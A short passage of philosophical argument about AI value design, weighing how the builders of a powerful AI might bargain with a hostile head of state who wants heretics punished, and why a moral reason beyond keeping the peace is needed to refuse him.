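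The hardest political case is a hostile party with real power. A believer with a vote but no army can do little if the AI ignores his wish to see heretics punished, but a head of state with the same wish might be able to stop the project or build a rival AI. The builders may have to offer him something, and they could give him territory, prestige or a larger share of the resources while still refusing to have the heretics punished. If he will accept nothing else, the argument from peace implies that they should grant his wish, so they need a moral reason to refuse.
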